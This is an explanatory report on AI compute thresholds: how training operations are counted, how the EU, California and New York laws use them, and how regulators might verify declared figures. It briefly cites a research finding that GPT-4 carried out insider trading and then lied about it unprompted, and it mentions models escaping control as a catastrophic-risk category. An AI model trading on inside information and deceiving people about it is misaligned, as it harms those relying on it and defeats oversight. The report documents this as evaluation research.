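# Compute thresholds for regulating frontier AI models, and the limits of what outsiders can learn about those models

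## Background: how frontier models are built and why laws count operations

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. If a developer uses more than that number to train an AI model, the law either presumes something about the model, typically that it could cause large-scale harm, or imposes duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models sets it at 10^26, ten times as many. "Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, but California's law defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

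### How developers build a model

Frontier models are neural networks, which are made up of simple processing units connected to one another. Numbers called parameters, or weights, set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters. The parameters start out close to random, and the network produces nonsense until they are adjusted in a process called training.

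A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens, short pieces that are often words or parts of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens for the largest models. Each adjustment consists of multiplications and additions, so training takes more arithmetic when the model has more parameters or the text is longer.

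This first and largest stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has little training in doing what a user asks.

Post-training makes the base model useful, and it has two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known one or whether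 a piece of code runs. The *Safety Report* describes post-training as only moderately compute-intensive, but finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

The developer then combines the model with other software (a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests) to make a product. GPT-5 is a model in this sense and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. The thresholds apply to models.

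Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes very little computation compared with training. But a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total computation used for inference can exceed that used for training by several orders of magnitude. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more computation per request than earlier models.

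Pre-training, post-training and the production of artificial training data use compute before release. Inference for customers and any later rounds of fine-tuning use it afterwards. Training also involves a good deal of inference, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate answers before anyone can score them. Compute thresholds concern the computation that goes into making the model, and the laws differ on which activities count toward the total.

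Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, and anyone with enough hardware can download them, run them and train them further. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers send their requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and change or withdraw the model at any time. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the *Safety Report* says its safeguards are easier to remove. The report also credits open release with large benefits for research and for firms that could never afford to train such a model themselves. Outsiders can count the parameters in a downloaded file, but they can't tell from it how much text the developer trained the model on.

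### What 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 amount to

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers advertise the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, which is easy to confuse with the total because the abbreviations look alike. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the per-second figure corresponds to the car's speed.

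Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

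Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates the price of training in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumes Nvidia's later H100 chip, low-precision arithmetic, 40% of the chip's top speed in practice, and a 2024 bulk rental price of $2 per chip-hour. He then adds 50% for crashes and mistakes. The table gives his results for 10^25 and 10^26; the row for 10^23 and the column for a ninety-day run follow from his assumptions by arithmetic.

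| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Chip rent | Rent with Clark's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 35,000 | 16 | $69,000 | $104,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.5 million | 1,600 | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 35 million | 16,000 | $69 million | $104 million |

These figures are rough. For the older A100, running at 60% of top speed and rented at 80 cents an hour, Clark calculates $119 million for 10^26 operations before any margin. The figures also cover only chip rent for one training run, not staff, data or earlier experiments. The *Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The orders of magnitude are still useful for judging who could pay for a run. A university group could pay for 10^23 operations and a well-funded start-up for 10^25, which Clark guessed the French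 company Mistral had already done. He thought very few companies had yet spent $100 million on a single run.

### Why a regulator would count operations

A government may want the developers of dangerous models to test them, protect the parameters from theft and report accidents. These duties are most useful if they apply before anything has gone wrong, and for an open-weight model some of them are of little use after release. They also take a lot of money and work, both for the developer and for the officials who have to read the results, and most models don't warrant it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017, and judges that the smaller general-purpose models among them have not posed extreme risks.

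Nobody knows what a model can do before it exists, and new abilities sometimes appear without warning as models grow. This makes ability, the obvious criterion, hard to use when choosing which models to regulate. The *Safety Report* describes a wider version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

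A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips and the money in advance. Heim and Koessler make this early availability central to their case for compute thresholds. They concede that capability tests or direct estimates of risk would track danger better, but argue that these are hard to obtain and come late, while a first filter has to be cheap and available early. In their view, the threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

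The argument for compute thresholds starts with the claim that using more training compute, on a larger model and more data, produces a model that makes fewer prediction errors. A model that predicts better can usually do more, such as write working software or explain a laboratory procedure. A more capable model can also do more damage, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its developer never intended. More people will also rely on it, so its ordinary failures will do more harm. The argument concludes that the law should impose more requirements on whoever trains such a model. Each step is a claim about what generally happens, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

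### A short history of the thresholds

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI by use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not. This left no obvious place for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which the Act later called general-purpose AI models, because one such model may underlie thousands of applications. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts how the gap was closed. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied on the question since August 2021, so he is not neutral, but the steps he lists are official and dated. The Slovenian presidency of the EU Council raised separate treatment for these models in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament proposed a tiered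 regime in June 2023. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The law then needed some property of a model to determine which duties applied.

The United States set the first threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a small model might already be dangerous. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its threshold at 10^25. The tenfold gap between the two general thresholds reflects a difference in aim. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and above that of any model publicly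 known when the article appeared. The American threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, while the European one covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which were already on the market.

California nearly adopted a third threshold in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which also used 10^26 operations, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked the Biden order on taking office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the reporting rule meant to implement it. For a time, the AI Act was the only one of the three that had not been vetoed or revoked.

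States revived the idea. California enacted a narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's backers responded to opposition by dropping mandatory independent audits, excluding models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. New York followed with the RAISE Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of state and federal texts, also covers an Illinois bill that was awaiting signature at the time.

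Federal policy has taken a different course. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to new models. It relies on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls and outside audits that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals in Congress as of early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, included a compute threshold. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the threshold because an earlier federal draft had relied on revenue alone,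 which would have let a rich laboratory with nothing yet to sell train frontier models without any obligations under the law.

### Who builds, tests and supervises the models

A few companies train models near the frontier. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Others include Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China.

Outside evaluators test models they did not build. In November 2023, for example, Apollo Research showed that GPT-4 could carry out insider trading and then lie about it without being told to do either. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute campaigns for compulsory audits of all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

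Some governments have their own institutes for this work. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator with the power to fine a company.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Uuk puts its staff at more than 125, with a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it on matters such as which models belong in the strictest class. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself, order a model off the market or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

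## What training compute is and how it is counted

Nearly all training compute goes into matrix multiplications, and most estimates leave out the rest. The AI Act uses a broader measure, cumulative compute, which also includes some of the work around training, such as generating data. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) examined how to count both in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The study is not the Commission's official position, and the Commission's own guidelines differ from it in several places.

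Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. Compute thresholds do not count the compute used to run a model, which equals the training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

The Biden order also asked companies to report on clusters of chips with a combined theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster performs 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in a month. Some proposals for international agreements limit both training compute and cluster speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. One would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. Another sets a separate limit for post-training, at a tenth of its limit for training as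 a whole.

The relationship between training cost and operation count changes over time. Erben and colleagues note that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the same sum buys twice as many operations after a little over two years. There is also no standard for which costs to include.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers don't count operations one by one. They can estimate the total from the model and its training data:

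C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The training program then works backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4N, for a total of about 6N operations per token.

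A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula this way. A model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would count as a 40-billion-parameter model. The formula omits attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a text with one another. Attention takes up a larger share of the arithmetic as texts get longer.

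The other method starts from the hardware:

C = n × L × H × U

Here n is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical top speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Top speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so using the wrong figure doubles or halves the answer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches to 8-bit finishes sooner but does not lower its total.

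### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published the figures that both formulas need. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

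which is also the total Meta reports for pre-training.

The chip time comes from Meta's model card, a short technical summary that accompanies a release. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces the card for the whole model family and lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest model. On the 16,384 chips that Meta used at most, that is 78 days. Meta's lowest utilisation figure is 38%, and with it the hardware formula gives

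(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results are less close than they look, because 38% is the wrong figure for most of the run. Meta measured it while training on very long texts, a stage that covered about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. On texts of normal length, the same number of chips reached 41%. Using that figure raises the hardware estimate to 4.5 × 10^25, or 19% above the result of the simple formula.

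| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count including attention (Erben and colleagues) | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 41%, less 10% for lost time | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Attention explains part of the gap. Scaling NVIDIA's figure for the operations this model needs per 8,192-token text to the full training data also gives about 4.1 × 10^25. The rest is probably lost time. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and says only that its chips did useful training more than 90% of the time. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, subtracting 10% lowers the hardware estimate to the detailed count. The hours may also include post-training, but Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning added only about 1%.

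None of these differences matter legally here, because every estimate is about four times the EU threshold and less than half of California's. They matter more for a model near a threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. The study's main text proposes the geometric mean and its annex proposes the harmonic mean, but both give 4.0 × 10^25 for Llama.

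The European Commission is less strict and lets a developer use either method, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore declare 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

### What "cumulative" covers

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act extends the count to everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. It does not specify how far back the count should go, so a developer could plausibly include everything from failed experiments to the training of other models that contributed to the final one.

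Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly changes its parameters. The Commission uses this broad count to decide whether a model falls into the strictest class. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

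Erben and colleagues propose a rule they call "inclusion by default". A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Everything else is excluded, so despite its name the rule leaves out more than the Commission's does. Developers would also not have to itemise minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about a particular one.

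| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Training a "teacher" model | Excluded | Normally excluded |
| Separately trained models merged into one | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once |
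| Abandoned experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tests of the finished model | Excluded | Excluded |

The two approaches differ most on synthetic data. Developers often have a model write several candidate examples and keep only the best. For Llama 3.1, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and had a scoring model pick one. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate every answer, including the discarded ones, and this can exceed the compute used to train on the answers kept. If a model generates ten tokens for each one kept, generation takes 20 operations per parameter, while training a model of the same size on the kept token takes only 6.

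Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data because the same data can serve any number of models, and because an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. They also worry that a company that generates its own data would be treated differently from one that buys it. These are good practical objections, but the Commission's reading is closer to the law, since the recital explicitly names synthetic data generation, as the study acknowledges. However, the Commission exempts public data, so a developer could apparently reduce its total by publishing the data it had generated.

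In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The compute a teacher uses to generate private training data can count towards the student's total, but the Commission does not require developers to include the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller models in the Llama 3.1 family. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fiftieth of the larger model's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical ways to enforce such rules, lists distillation among the techniques developers could use to get around a threshold.

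Reinforcement learning raises the opposite problem, because the simple formula can miss most of the computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search that produced one training move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took 10^11, about 500 times fewer. They would count both, since the moves were tailored to the program's skill at that moment and would be much less useful to another program. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result. For a language model, a developer using the parameter-based method therefore has to add about two operations per parameter for every token the model generates during reinforcement learning. The hardware method counts these operations automatically, but it can't separate them from other work on the same chips that the law excludes.

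Training compute for a merged model is simple to count when a developer averages several snapshots from one training run, as Meta did, because each snapshot's total already includes the compute used for the earlier ones. Counting is harder when a developer combines finished models. Suppose it combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because the combination may be no more capable than its parts, but they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission wants the count to include the training behind any reused parameters, which suggests a total of 10^26.

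Whether to count discarded runs is less disputed. Before training Llama 3.1, Meta trained many small models, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each, to find the best design. These runs contributed to the final model only through what Meta's researchers learned from them, and the Commission does not count such compute.

### Later updates and the moment of crossing

Developers keep training models after release. The recital refers to enhancement before deployment, but the European Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. It expects developers to track total compute throughout, so a model released below the threshold can cross it through later updates. A separate rule applies when another company modifies the model.

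Most developers will know much earlier. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have to notify the Commission within two weeks, reporting the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. Meta's account of Llama 3.1 suggests that estimating this early is realistic. Meta started with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and used small experiments to work out the best model for that budget. They pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built. Meta must therefore have known that it would exceed 10^25 before it settled the model's exact size.

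According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of its maximum compute 3 to 12 months before training and firmer estimates 2 to 6 weeks before, after its scaling experiments. It then commits the chips and fixes the configuration. They recommend notification at that point, when the estimate is reliable but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They give inconsistent timings for it, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training.

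A regulator can learn little about danger from an early notice, because there is no model to test yet. The study therefore suggests a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final. It also warns that this timeline assumes distinct training runs. A developer that updates its models continuously has no single point at which it commits to a run, so the study suggests that it notify the regulator when it adopts a training plan that would take it over the threshold within a set period.

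### Checking a declared figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to verify them.

The simplest check is to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold discrepancy as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. But an honest developer's estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check catches only large errors. The two methods are also not fully independent. Utilisation is usually calculated by dividing the operations the model should have needed by the number the chips could have performed in the same time, so multiplying by it partly returns the number the developer started with. A regulator could also check electricity use. At the 700 watts per chip in Meta's model card, the chips alone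 would have used about 22 gigawatt-hours in the Llama run. But the developer supplies most of the inputs to these checks, so one that falsified them consistently would pass.

Cloud companies could provide evidence of how much compute a developer used. They know how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing. These records give an upper bound on the size of a training run. They help less when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company, and a determined developer could split a run between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from the companies.

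A regulator can also compare a model's performance with that of other models with the same declared compute. If the model performs much better, its developer may have under-reported. The developer may also have had better data or a good teacher model, so an unusual score is a reason to ask questions but does not prove under-reporting. Employees may be a regulator's best source on a carefully falsified declaration, because they know what happened. EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

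### Finding runs that nobody declared

If a developer doesn't declare a training run, the regulator has no compute figure to check. To rule out undeclared runs, the regulator has to find everyone with enough chips for a large run and show that none of them carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of big clusters. Regulators would get much of the map from company announcements and chip sales, and satellite images or power consumption might reveal clusters that their owners had not disclosed.

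The regulator then has to determine what the chips were used for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had stayed below a threshold. The developer would provide verified records of all the work done in its data centres, showing that none of it was part of a training run above the threshold and that it accounted for all the available capacity. The records could be designed to keep the content of the work private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a lighter version, in which the inspector establishes how much computing power went to AI development and examines only that part.

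Either way, the accounts have to be nearly complete. A cluster of 16,384 H100s running at 40% of top speed performs about 5 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, so a secret run of 10^25 would take only a fifth of that time. Honest records also leave gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 operations may have required 1.5 × 10^25 from the hardware. The Commission's guidelines exclude these repeats from the count. Two such runs would leave 10^25 operations unexplained, as many as the secret run would use.

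Chips that log their own activity could close some of these gaps, but Erben and colleagues say the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from governments, chip makers and cloud companies around the world. For now, they are somewhat reassured that few companies have enough chips for a training run above the threshold. That argument is weaker at 10^25 than at 10^26, because on Clark's assumptions a 10^25 run takes only about 1,600 rented H100s for ninety days.

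## How each law turns an amount of compute into legal duties

Lawmakers have used compute figures in three different ways, and a company above the line has different options under each.

California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer cannot avoid that classification by showing that the model is harmless, and the law does not cover models trained with fewer operations, even if they turn out to be dangerous.

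Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most capable, but the developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the same class.

The other European figure, 10^23, appears in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. The Commission uses it only as an indication of which models it will normally treat as general-purpose. A developer whose model falls on either side of the figure can still argue for a different classification based on what the model does.

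These differences matter most when the compute threshold misclassifies a model. A definition is predictable, but only the legislature can correct it. A presumption lets officials correct individual mistakes, but they then have to argue about the model's capabilities, which counting operations was supposed to avoid.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties under the AI Act. The Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" but gives no compute threshold, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if the developer used more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or can turn a written prompt into images or video.

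The Commission chose 10^23 operations as roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, an unusually large dataset and more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The guidelines also allow exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations produces text, but it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, so the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify if it is versatile enough.

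The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give usable information to companies that build products on the model. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

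### The presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text consolidated to 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Because this figure is fixed while the definition moves with the frontier, a model that matched the best systems of 2023 may be far behind today's best and still exceed the threshold.

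The developer can use its two-week notification to contest the presumption. Article 52, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets it attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, not on the company's small size or the model's low number of users.

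The timing makes a rebuttal difficult. A developer that notifies before training starts has no finished model to test, so it can offer only forecasts, such as those based on results from smaller models of the same design. It must also comply with the duties of the class unless and until the Commission accepts its arguments.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported to it, it can designate the model on its own initiative. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection for trade secrets.

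The European Commission can change the figure without a new act of Parliament by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, normally three months. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change with algorithms and hardware and should be supplemented by capability benchmarks.

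### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. It has to show that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to cover.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria. Several concern how the model was built: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which officials may also infer from cost, time or energy use. Others concern what the model can do, including the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

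The remaining criteria concern how widely a model is used. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts. The Commission could therefore designate a model partly because so many businesses use it, even if it was somewhat behind the frontier.

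A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but must wait at least six months after the decision and give new and detailed reasons.

This power lets the Act cover models below the compute threshold, but the Commission has to find them first. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations clearly has to report it, while a developer below that threshold has to judge for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones.

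### What Article 55 requires

A developer in the systemic-risk class has four duties in addition to those for all general-purpose models. It must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
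- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The Act has no higher tier, so the same four duties apply at 1.1 × 10^25 operations and at 10^27, whether the developer is a start-up or Google. The fine for a breach can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

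Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others built, and the AI Office could hardly supervise all of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

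The modification threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25, and about 3.3 × 10^25 if it was trained with 10^26. In the second case, a company could use three times as much compute as the systemic-risk threshold on a modification without reaching the modification threshold.

Few developers publish how much compute they used to train a model. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, this substitute limit is a tenth of the normal one, so a modifier can come under the law because the original developer did not publish its compute.

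A modifier that becomes a provider can limit its documentation to what it changed, such as the new training data. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

### California's definition and revenue test

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad dataset using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

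California's count includes operations on whole numbers, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. California's list of activities omits the generation of synthetic data, which the Commission counts if the data stay private. Because California's count "shall include" the listed activities, a regulator could argue that it should include others too. For now, a developer may have to report a larger total under the AI Act than the one it uses under California's law.

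The law then divides developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The basic report gives a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against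 safety staff who report serious dangers.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects the model's parameters. Their transparency reports must summarise the model's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using frontier models inside the company.

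Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company above 10^26 therefore doesn't face this penalty if it fails to publish the required reports or disclose incidents. Its employees do have separate legal protection against retaliation.

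Only the legislature can change the figure, but from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths,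 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law in how it defines a frontier model and divides duties by company size. New York is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also requires large developers to explain "in detail" how they handle each risk in their frameworks. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

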